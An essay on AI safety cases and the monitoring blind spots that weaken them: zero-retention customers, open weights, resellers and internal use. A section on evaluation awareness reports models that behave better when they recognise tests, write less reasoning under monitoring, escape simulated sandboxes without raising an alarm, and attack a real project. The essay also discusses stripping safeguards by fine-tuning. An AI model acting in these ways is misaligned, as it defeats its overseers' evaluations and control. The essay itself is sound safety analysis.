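The overall rate is 11.3 in a million, and 88% of it comes from 0.1% of conversations. Further work on the zero-retention customers would hardly affect the total. The developer would do better to find out how many altered copies are in use and what people do with them, since it also has the least evidence about these questions.

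### When a model suspects a test

Displacement is less of a concern for a model's own mistakes, because the model doesn't choose which customers have their conversations stored. The mistakes could still be unevenly distributed if the model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing or watching it.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some have weakened faster than the institute expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings. The article also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in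 its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning.

The institute also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without raising an alarm 45% of the time, which amounts to about 16% of all runs. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of their attempts.

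Thinking about a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points to a more relevant figure in Anthropic's documentation. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge using readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can turn the 43% into a ratio.

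The experiments that do measure an effect differ on its direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same change cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 behaved this way generally, a test it recognised would understate its failure rate by a factor of about five. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

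Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite. They compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did make a significant difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions. This may partly explain the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating, because the added line mentioned both the test and its purpose.

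Both experiments concern the step from tests to real use. A safety case also needs evidence about the step from monitored to unmonitored use, and there is less of it. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. This shows that the agents responded to being told about monitoring, but not whether they behaved better. To behave well only when monitored, a model would also have to recognise which conversations are monitored. An ordinary request from a zero-retention customer may look the same as any other, but an agent on a private computer could find out that it has no network connection.

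Models don't always recognize tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built simulated research tasks set at an AI company and found that four models from 2025 did little better than guessing when asked to tell the test runs from real deployment data. Williams and colleagues' forecasts, which start from real conversations, also raised about as much suspicion of testing as ordinary use did. But newer models may be better at recognizing tests, and Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that two open models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can tell when someone is evaluating them.

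Good and bad results in a test therefore deserve different weight. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the model that had attacked a real open-source project during the institute's July tests. In re-enactments, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that its surroundings are simulated.

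Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret. Neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in UK AISI's tests. UK AISI called this encouraging but could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated. More realistic tests would reduce that doubt, but a developer can't take realistic prompts for unmonitored use from its own logs.

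## Safety arguments that do not depend on monitoring

A developer that cannot estimate the failure rate in unmonitored use may still have grounds to argue that this use is safe enough. It can claim that the model is incapable of the harm, that safeguards inside the weights will survive attempts to remove them, or that the model adds little to what people could already do. It can also limit its top-level claim to the use it monitors. These arguments do not require records of unmonitored use, but they all require other evidence, some of which goes out of date.

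### Inability

According to an inability argument, a model cannot cause the harm in question even if someone tries to make it do so. If that is right, it doesn't matter whether anyone is watching. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. In simplified form, it has four premises:

1. The developer has identified the easiest ways for the model to contribute to serious harm, specifying the attacker, the method and the target for each.
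2. The test tasks are close enough to these attacks that a model that fails the tasks would not help with the attacks.
3. The model scores below the level at which it would give an attacker real help.
4. The testers got as much out of the model as a real attacker could.

In the main example, an attacker with some technical knowledge but no hacking expertise wants to find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a flaw in a computer system to find a hidden string of text. The third premise holds if the model doesn't raise this attacker's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice.

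Goemans and colleagues list several defeaters: a company under commercial pressure may pick tasks that its model does badly, a state may have better training data than the testers, and a model may deliberately underperform. The template also still needs some monitoring. Nobody can test in advance for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the developer has to watch for them after release and be ready to take the model offline. This may be too slow for models with open weights, and nobody can take downloaded copies offline.

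OpenAI tested the fourth premise unusually rigorously before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), its researchers simulated an expert attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. To make it better at biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to find errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. To improve its hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

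The altered gpt-oss model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored below o3 on every hacking test except those in simulated networks, where neither model completed an attack without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model had not reached High in biology or hacking.

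METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR's main remaining concern was the threshold in the third premise. OpenAI said it had set its biology thresholds internally but did not show them to METR. The threshold matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was then using, so the judgement that o3 was below High seems to have depended heavily on the fourth, which was about protocols. OpenAI later added a second protocol test, and o3 fell short of the expert baseline on that one too.

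METR's review also left out a plausible route to harm. A biology start-up with a bigger budget than OpenAI's imagined attacker might retrain the model for legitimate research and publish the result, which anyone could then misuse. Even so, Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning before release.

Even a sound inability argument weakens over time. A published model's weights don't change, but attackers get better software to run around it, more training data, and stronger models to teach it. Suppose the altered model scores 48 on a test where 60 would mean real help, and better techniques add four points a year. The argument then holds for three years, but copies of the model can last indefinitely. Once the argument no longer holds, the developer of a closed model can add classifiers or withdraw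 the model, but the developer of an open one can do neither. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends setting lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

The argument may not be available for newer models. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed model released in July 2025, as having High capability in biology. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by months, so some may well have reached that level by now, although the gap in scientific work is wider than average. The gpt-oss results are not evidence about these later models.

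### Safeguards in the weights

A developer whose model is too capable for an inability argument can try to make it less capable in one dangerous field. The developer then has to show that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, that restoring the knowledge would take more resources than the likely attackers have, and that the model would be of little use to someone who supplied the knowledge from elsewhere.

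Training-data filtering removes dangerous text before the model can learn from it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data that excluded documents containing suspicious biological terms. In one version, a classifier checked some of the suspicious documents and restored the harmless ones. The most elaborate filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the paper found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

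The attack was still cheap in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or about $140 at an assumed $4 per processor-hour. The attacker in OpenAI's tests could have spent 7,000 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run many more, but they argue that good training data may be harder to get than computing power. The harmless stand-in data they used and its test questions had cost more than $200,000 to make. Research that Casper and colleagues cite shows that the contents of the training data strongly affect how well such attacks work. It is less clear how much effort an attacker would need to make a dataset on real threats.

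*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared removing whole documents from training data with removing individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed a thirtieth as much computing power to predict medical text as well as a model trained on document-filtered data, and less than one 7,000th as much to match one trained on token-filtered data. Encouragingly, both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models.

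They also measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore the medical knowledge. Restoring it took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents, found a much larger, tenfold advantage. The two studies differ in subject, model size and the safeguards they used for comparison, so a developer can't assume that either study's figures apply to its own model.

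Developers may be able to improve on filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and trained the model to get worse at medical text while it learned everything else. Restoring the medical knowledge of a billion-parameter model then took over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another approach: confining the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights and removing that part before release. Developers could keep the complete model for trusted users.

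There is less evidence from large models. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model was no weaker in biology than its general ability would predict. This doesn't refute the smaller experiments, because halving the data is much less drastic than removing it. But those experiments used models too weak to be dangerous, and they used multiple-choice questions or medical articles in place of real threats.

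Filtering also has limits that more thorough filtering would not remove. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies. An additional safeguard reduced this problem in *Deep Ignorance*, but no defence there withstood an attacker who also fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the information could simply read it, so the model adds little. That reply is less convincing when the model is an agent that can find documents, combine them and explain them to a novice. Filtering is also hard to apply where harmful and useful knowledge overlap, as in computer security. It seems to work for facts but not for inclinations such as toxicity, so it is unlikely to help if the model is misaligned.

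Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards hard to remove from a finished model, but it has done poorly in independent tests. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of steps of malicious fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues put the best result from outside testers at several hundred. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences, to nine kinds of attack. The study tried 40 settings for each attack and discarded any that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by more than a tenth. On a scale of harmfulness from 0 to 1, every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. A safety case for an open-weight model should therefore rely little on such training, at least until a defence survives a test of this kind.

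### Marginal risk

A developer can also concede that its model could cause harm and argue that releasing it makes little difference. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus in favour of this approach. The argument works if attackers already have an alternative, the new model would help them little more, and the alternative will remain available whatever the developer decides.

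Alongside the inability argument, OpenAI argued that gpt-oss would add little risk beyond existing open models. On most of its biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues gave extra training to gpt-oss but not to its rivals, so they probably overestimated how much it added. But they compared only test scores, and a model that is easier to run or adapt than its rivals may add risk even if its scores are no higher.

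Defenders of open release also argue that an attacker needs more than a model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points to banks that can stop fraud, social media companies that can remove content, and suppliers that can control the ingredients of weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that researchers have also stripped the safeguards from closed models, using the developers' own paid fine-tuning services. Restricting open weights would not close that route. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data and close an account, which makes fine-tuning of closed models easier to police than fine-tuning of open ones.

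Many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it raises an attacker's chance of success by less than 10% compared with the best model already available, and each new release raises it by 5%. Every release passes, but after 20 of them an attacker's chance of success is about 2.7 times what it was at the start (1.05²⁰). If the developer had instead compared each model with the technology of 2023, the second release would have failed, because 1.05² is slightly more than 1.10.

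The choice of baseline can therefore decide the result. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. The second baseline also rises whenever a less careful developer releases a model. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, but without comparable tests. The next developer can use those models as its baseline, although nobody has established how dangerous they are.

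GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which nobody notices each small increase in risk. It also warns that one company's lower standards may lead many others to lower theirs at once. Some harms, it notes, grow with the number of users. People harmed by one model's bad medical advice are no better off because another model gives the same advice. A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, objects on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering lives, and that developers should coordinate to avoid unacceptable risks.

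Holding back one model may achieve little if a rival will release its equivalent next month, but every developer can reason the same way, and rivals' decisions depend partly on each other. It would be better to set an absolute limit as well, which Wallace and colleagues themselves recommend considering. The limit could change as defences improve. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* argues that above a certain level of biological ability, open release would kill many people in expectation, but that much better screening of synthetic DNA orders could reduce the danger.

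The argument also fails for the first model to reach a new level of capability, because that model has no equivalent. This limits its use for closed models. Until open models catch up with a developer's most capable model, the developer cannot correctly claim that its unmonitored zero-retention customers could do the same things with an open model.

### A narrower claim

A developer can legitimately leave unmonitored use out of its safety case, because every safety case has limits. The definition that Feakins and colleagues quote refers to a system that is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The safety case for a self-driving car, for example, may cover only certain roads, speeds and weather conditions, which engineers call the car's operational design domain. The car is built to recognise when it is about to leave that domain and can then pull over or hand control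 to a driver.

For a language model, the argument requires a clear boundary that the developer can enforce, good evidence about use inside it, and someone to account for use outside it. A company that sells one chat assistant and stores every conversation can meet the first two requirements fairly easily. If it also has zero-retention customers, stating that its case doesn't cover them is more honest than applying the failure rate from monitored use to everyone, because readers then know what the evidence supports.

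Open weights keep working when somebody uses them outside the boundary, and licences are hard to enforce. A temporary boundary, as in a staged release, is more realistic. Tse and colleagues describe how the Chinese company Z.AI, which helped write their framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access and offered it through its own service, and published the weights last. A safety case that covers only monitored use can hold during the earlier stages, but the company needs a different argument once it publishes the weights.

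Problems also arise when several parties narrow their claims at once. A developer may exclude traffic that goes through cloud platforms. A platform may vouch for the security of its servers but not for what its customers do with the model, and a customer may assume that the developer has dealt with the risk. Each can write an accurate safety case while nobody takes responsibility for the excluded use. Goemans and colleagues note that a complete case must show that individually acceptable risks are also acceptable in total, but no single party here has to show that.

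Most of the harm may also occur in the excluded part. In the invented example with an overall rate of 11.3 failures per million conversations, copies with their safeguards removed made up 0.1% of use but contributed 10 of the 11.3. A developer that excluded those copies could correctly report about 1.3 per million, but the copies would still harm just as many people. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that open release shifts the burden of managing risk to users and communities. Casper and colleagues add that responsibility for a harm is harder to assign when many people in several countries have modified a model.

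A developer can fairly say that it can't answer for everything strangers do, especially when someone steals an access key or resells the model in secret. This defense is weaker when the developer created the unmonitored channel itself, by publishing weights or signing a zero-retention contract. In those cases, the developer should at least state how much use its safety case excludes, or admit that it doesn't know, and name whoever has agreed to account for that use. If nobody has agreed, the developer needs one of the other arguments to cover it.

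### Matching arguments to blind regions

The table shows where each argument could work if its evidence is sound. Languages with weak detectors count as unmonitored. The last column gives the conditions under which a developer could reasonably leave a use out of its claim.

| Use | Inability | Safeguards in the weights | Marginal risk | Leaving it out of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights on other people's machines | Yes, if skilled testers altered the model first | Partly, against attackers with little money or data | Yes, if an equally capable open model exists | Leaves nobody answerable |
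| Closed model on a user's device | Yes, most easily for small models | Partly | Usually, since small models have many equivalents | Only if the vendor makes a separate case for the device |
| Customers with zero data retention | Yes, but rarely for the most capable models | Partly | Only once open models have caught up | If the customer agrees to account for its own use |
| Cloud platforms and resellers | As for zero data retention | Partly | Only once open models have caught up | If an official platform makes its own case; nobody answers for shadow APIs |
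| Languages with weak detectors | Yes, if tests cover the model's strongest languages | Partly, if the filter also worked in that language | Only if open models are as capable in that language | Only if the product can refuse the language |
| Agentic pipelines | Only if tests include tools and many attempts | Weakly, since agents can look up missing knowledge | Only if open models are as good at long tasks | Difficult, since no single party sees the boundary |
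| The developer's own systems | Yes, if the model could not carry out serious sabotage or help staff do harm | Hardly at all against misalignment | No, since unreleased models may have no equivalent | No, since the developer alone is responsible |

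## Safety arguments that make monitoring a condition

When none of these arguments covers a model, a developer can make monitoring a condition of its top claim. The claim is then that the model is safe as long as somebody notices trouble and responds within a stated time. This suits capable closed models, because the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or restrict access after release. But in a blind region, the condition can fail without anyone knowing.

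### A month to respond

Clymer and colleagues work through such a case for a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The novice has less than $30,000 and has to spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The top claim is that the expected harm the assistant adds stays below a threshold with safeguards in place.

The safeguards include trained refusals, blocking classifiers, identity checks and account bans. The developer pays red-teamers to get dangerous requests answered and records how long it takes them. A separate team finds out how hard it is to open a new account after a ban. The results go into a formula for the harm expected in a year:

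expected harm = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting a time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer subtracts the harm it would expect if the assistant did not exist. Safeguards reduce *p*(*t*) by slowing attempts down. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them, where *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading the safeguards.

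Suppose a project needs 300 answers at ten a day, which takes 30 days, and evading the safeguards adds another 60. If 50 of every 100 people who start would persist for 30 days but only ten would persist for 90, the safeguards prevent four fifths of the successes. Now suppose account bans cause 40 of the 60 extra days. Someone who buys access from a reseller, whose customers all share its accounts, may avoid that delay and finish in 50 days. If 30 people would persist that long, three times as many would succeed as the developer calculated.

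After release, the developer keeps paying red-teamers, watches black markets for jailbreaks and updates its classifiers every day. If the estimated risk is heading for the threshold, the developer has one month to bring it down, if necessary by restricting access. To check whether a month is enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that works on any request and suddenly defeats all safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the threshold. The month starts when the developer identifies the problem, so the developer would have about two months to notice it.

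Much of this warning system works without user logs. If a jailbreak is for sale, the developer can buy it even if the only people using it are customers with zero data retention. But a blind region can undermine the premise that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the ones people face. That premise was false for Anthropic's contractors, whose platforms had no biological classifiers running. With open weights, the premises that the developer can restrict access and that no outsider can remove the safeguards also fail.

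Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too slow if someone can cause the harm within days or with a handful of requests. They also assume in their simulation that the new jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try to cause harm, which seems doubtful for a jailbreak that makes the news.

### Thresholds that reopen a case

A developer can also decide in advance which measurements would make it revise its argument. This idea, called a dynamic safety case, comes from aviation. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) describe their earlier work, including *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), as the first to suggest connecting safety monitoring to changes in the argument. The 2015 paper used an aviation example. Cârlan and colleagues adapted the approach to frontier AI in 2024. According to *A Structured Approach to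 Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Cârlan's team proposed a partly automated system that links each claim to live measurements called safety performance indicators.

Denney and Pai define an indicator as a metric, a threshold and an exposure. Their example, for aircraft that taxi by themselves, is at most one sideways departure from the runway in a million taxi operations. An indicator this strict is an imprecise test. If the true rate is exactly one in a million, there is a 26% chance of two or more departures in a million operations, which would reopen a sound safety case. If the true rate is twice as high, there is still a 41% chance of one or none, which would leave the case unchallenged.

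An indicator works only if its metric counts every relevant event in the usage it covers. Suppose a developer divides its recorded failures by all conversations, but only half of the conversations leave a record. The true failure rate can then reach twice the threshold before the indicator reaches the threshold. If misuse moves to channels without records, the indicator improves even though the misuse continues.

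Denney and Pai's main concern is practical drift, in which operators relax a safeguard slightly to improve performance, see no accidents and relax it again. The system looks as safe as before while the risk grows. An AI company could drift in the same way by sampling fewer logs or offering zero data retention to more customers. Each step would also reduce the number of flags. A separate indicator for coverage, with its own threshold, would reveal the change.

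Companies that build products on someone else's model have a further difficulty. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may update the model without notice, in which case nothing prompts the company to renew its evidence.

### Confidence in a chain of claims

The cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues relies on the developer responding to new types of attack within seven days. Monitoring must detect every such attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within five more days, and the developer must take the model offline within another day if the top claim no longer holds.

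*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses this chain to study how doubts combine. It gives the three claims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to 43%. The argument also depends on four supporting claims about whether the evidence and the steps fit together. With these included, confidence in the seven-day limit falls to about 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts instead of multiplying the probabilities, gives a confidence of zero.

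For 95% confidence in the seven-day limit, each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. This chain is only part of a full case, and a case with 50 components at 99.3% each would have an overall confidence of about 70%.

A blind region affects the first claim most, because that claim holds only if the developer detects every new attack. If there are ten attacks and the developer independently has a 90% chance of noticing each one in time, the chance of noticing all ten in time is 35%. Revising the safety case faster cannot make up for the missed attacks.

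Barrett and colleagues also identify a circularity. The method they use requires a developer to assess the risk from any doubt the developer leaves unresolved. But the template relies on monitoring because nobody can describe new attacks in advance, so nobody can say how likely they are or how much damage they would do if monitoring missed them. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand an attack that gets through.

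The arithmetic is too harsh. It treats the components as independent, although the same team and budget may be responsible for all of them. Each extra claim also lowers the total, so a case can score worse for being more thorough. Separate arguments for the same claim can help. If two arguments are independent and each has an 80% chance of being sound, there is only a 4% chance that both fail. But an argument from offline review and another from account-level review are not independent if both use the same logs.

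### Borrowing from functional safety

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems have a standard way to allow for faults that automatic checks miss. It appears in IEC 61508, the international standard for safety equipment that relies on electronics or software. A dangerous failure is one that would stop the equipment from working when somebody needs it. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the equipment's automatic self-tests detect. The rest stay hidden until a full inspection:

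rate of dangerous undetected failures = (1 − diagnostic coverage) × rate of dangerous failures

Suppose a shutdown system has one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and its self-tests detect 90% of them. The failures they miss then occur once per million hours on average. With one full inspection a year, a missed failure lasts half a year on average, or 4,380 hours. The chance that the system is out of action at a random moment, which engineers call the average probability of failure on demand, is about 4,380 / 1,000,000, or 0.44%. Failures that the self-tests detect add very little to this if staff repair them within hours.

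| Diagnostic coverage | Full inspection every year | Full inspection every month |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.8% | 0.15% |
| 90% | 0.44% | 0.037% |
| 99% | 0.044% | 0.0037% |

An AI developer can apply this almost directly to faults in its own monitoring equipment, such as a classifier that somebody has switched off or a log that has stopped recording. Better self-tests and more frequent inspections both help. With monthly tests of every platform, a fault like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms would last about two weeks on average instead of eleven months.

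The formula works much less well for misuse. A valve wears regardless of what the self-tests can detect, but people can shift their misuse to wherever monitoring is weakest, so the undetected share of misuse can grow while monitoring still covers 90% of traffic. That 90% is also a share of traffic, whereas diagnostic coverage is a share of failures, which engineers estimate by studying how each component can fail.

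Private copies of an open-weight model have no equivalent of the yearly inspection. In the shutdown example, if nobody inspected the equipment, the chance of a hidden failure would reach 8% after ten years and keep rising.

### What to write down

For each part of the model's use, a safety case that depends on monitoring should state the estimated coverage, the detector's measured sensitivity, the assumption that fills any gap, the party responsible, and the finding that would require withdrawing the claim. The next table shows an example for an invented company with a chat assistant.

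| Part of use | Coverage | Sensitivity | Assumption for what nobody sees | Responsible | Finding that withdraws the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own service, English (70%) | 100% | 85%, from 400 planted failures | Missed failures are no more severe than detected ones | The company | Sensitivity below 75% in a monthly test |
| Own service, other languages (10%) | 100% | Not measured | Failures at most five times as common as in English | The company | Readers find a higher rate in a random sample |
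| Cloud platform (12%) | 95% | 70%, from 100 planted failures | Unrecorded use resembles recorded use | The platform, by contract | A monthly test report fails to arrive |
| Zero data retention (8%) | 0% | None | Failures at most ten times as common as in monitored use | The customers, by contract | These customers had over ten times the usual flag rate before they switched |

Overall coverage here is 91%, but even if the failures were spread evenly and the detectors examined every record, the company could show that it catches only about 67% of the failures. Writing out the rows also reveals that two of the four assumptions are ratios nobody has measured.

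The last column is the hardest to fill in, because it needs a finding that somebody could actually make. "We will withdraw the claim if we discover serious misuse by zero-retention customers" means little if nobody is looking for that misuse. Useful signs for such customers come from elsewhere, such as their earlier flags, a jump in blocked requests or a report from the police. The claim should also lapse whenever a test report is late, so that it doesn't stand just because a broken monitor has reported nothing.

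The table covers only the parts of use that somebody thought to list. Anthropic reopened its own case and raised its risk rating after finding a channel it had left out. Barrett and colleagues recommend having people outside the company attack the safety case, as red-teamers attack a model, to find such omissions earlier. They mention an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. Someone involved said this was partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

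### What companies have committed themselves to

Few companies have published commitments this specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

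Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 43% on monitoring whether safeguards still work, but half of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Nine scored 10% or less on having a structured process for spotting new kinds of risk after release. No company set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Without a target, it is hard to say which findings would require a company to withdraw a safety claim. Anthropic's policy came closest by requiring the company, for models that need its stricter safeguards, to specify in advance what evidence would show that a system was operating within the accepted range of risk.

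These scores rate written policies, so a company with good monitoring but a vague policy scores badly, and one that breaks detailed promises can still score well. The assessors are from SaferAI, which helped write the policy of G42, the Emirati company that came third among the 12. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, so the results don't apply to its current commitments.

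### What the law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter, from working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, commits signatories to monitor a model after they place it on the market and to take serious incidents into account. They must reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, for example because safeguards have become much less effective or because a serious incident has involved a similar model. The second example helps with blind regions, since another company's incident may reveal a problem that does not appear in a developer's own logs.

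The drafters also note that information about the lead-up to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident, so companies need to keep track of that information beforehand. This is hard to do under zero data retention unless the customer keeps the records.

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary and does not prove compliance. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have all released prominent open-weight models, are not on the list. Companies that don't sign can show compliance in other ways. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, access models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

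The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. The developer of an open-source model that does pose systemic risk therefore has to monitor it without usage logs. The Code encourages information-sharing agreements with licensees and with companies that modify a model. These agreements could give the developer records from a hosting company, but not from someone who downloads the weights anonymously. A recall would not reach that person either.

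The Code only partly covers internal use. Signatories' frameworks have to take account of models they are developing or using, as well as those they sell, and the Code requires some testing throughout a model's life. But the duty to do post-market monitoring starts only when a model goes on the market. A company could do the required testing on a model that is only used internally and still have no record of what it does when staff use it.

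According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers internal deployment, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. What counts as a violation is still unclear. Because the fines depend on what a company has promised, a developer that writes "we may monitor internal use" risks less than one that promises to examine every record.

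### The objection of false precision

A safety case full of numbers can look more scientific than it is. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, many of them expert guesses, including how many people a year would attempt a catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues report that even the creators of the method they used advise caution with absolute probabilities and would apply them mainly to less critical systems. Numbers may also help a company produce what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document written to approve a decision somebody has already made.

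A developer that calls its risk "low" without giving numbers, while a tenth of its traffic is unmonitored, has still assumed something about that tenth. Readers cannot check that assumption unless it is stated. Barrett and colleagues found reliable figures hard to produce, but concluded that trying to produce them can improve a safety case. The attempt shows which doubts matter most and therefore what to investigate next.

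Ranges represent uncertainty more honestly than single figures, and they are often enough for a decision. Suppose experts put the number of attempts between two and 20 a year and the chance that each succeeds between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The expected number of successes is then between 0.0002 and 0.02 a year. If the limit in the top claim is 0.1, the claim holds across the whole range. If the limit is 0.001, we can't tell from the estimate whether the model is safe enough. The developer then needs better evidence or stronger safeguards, and choosing a convenient figure from the middle of the range would hide that.
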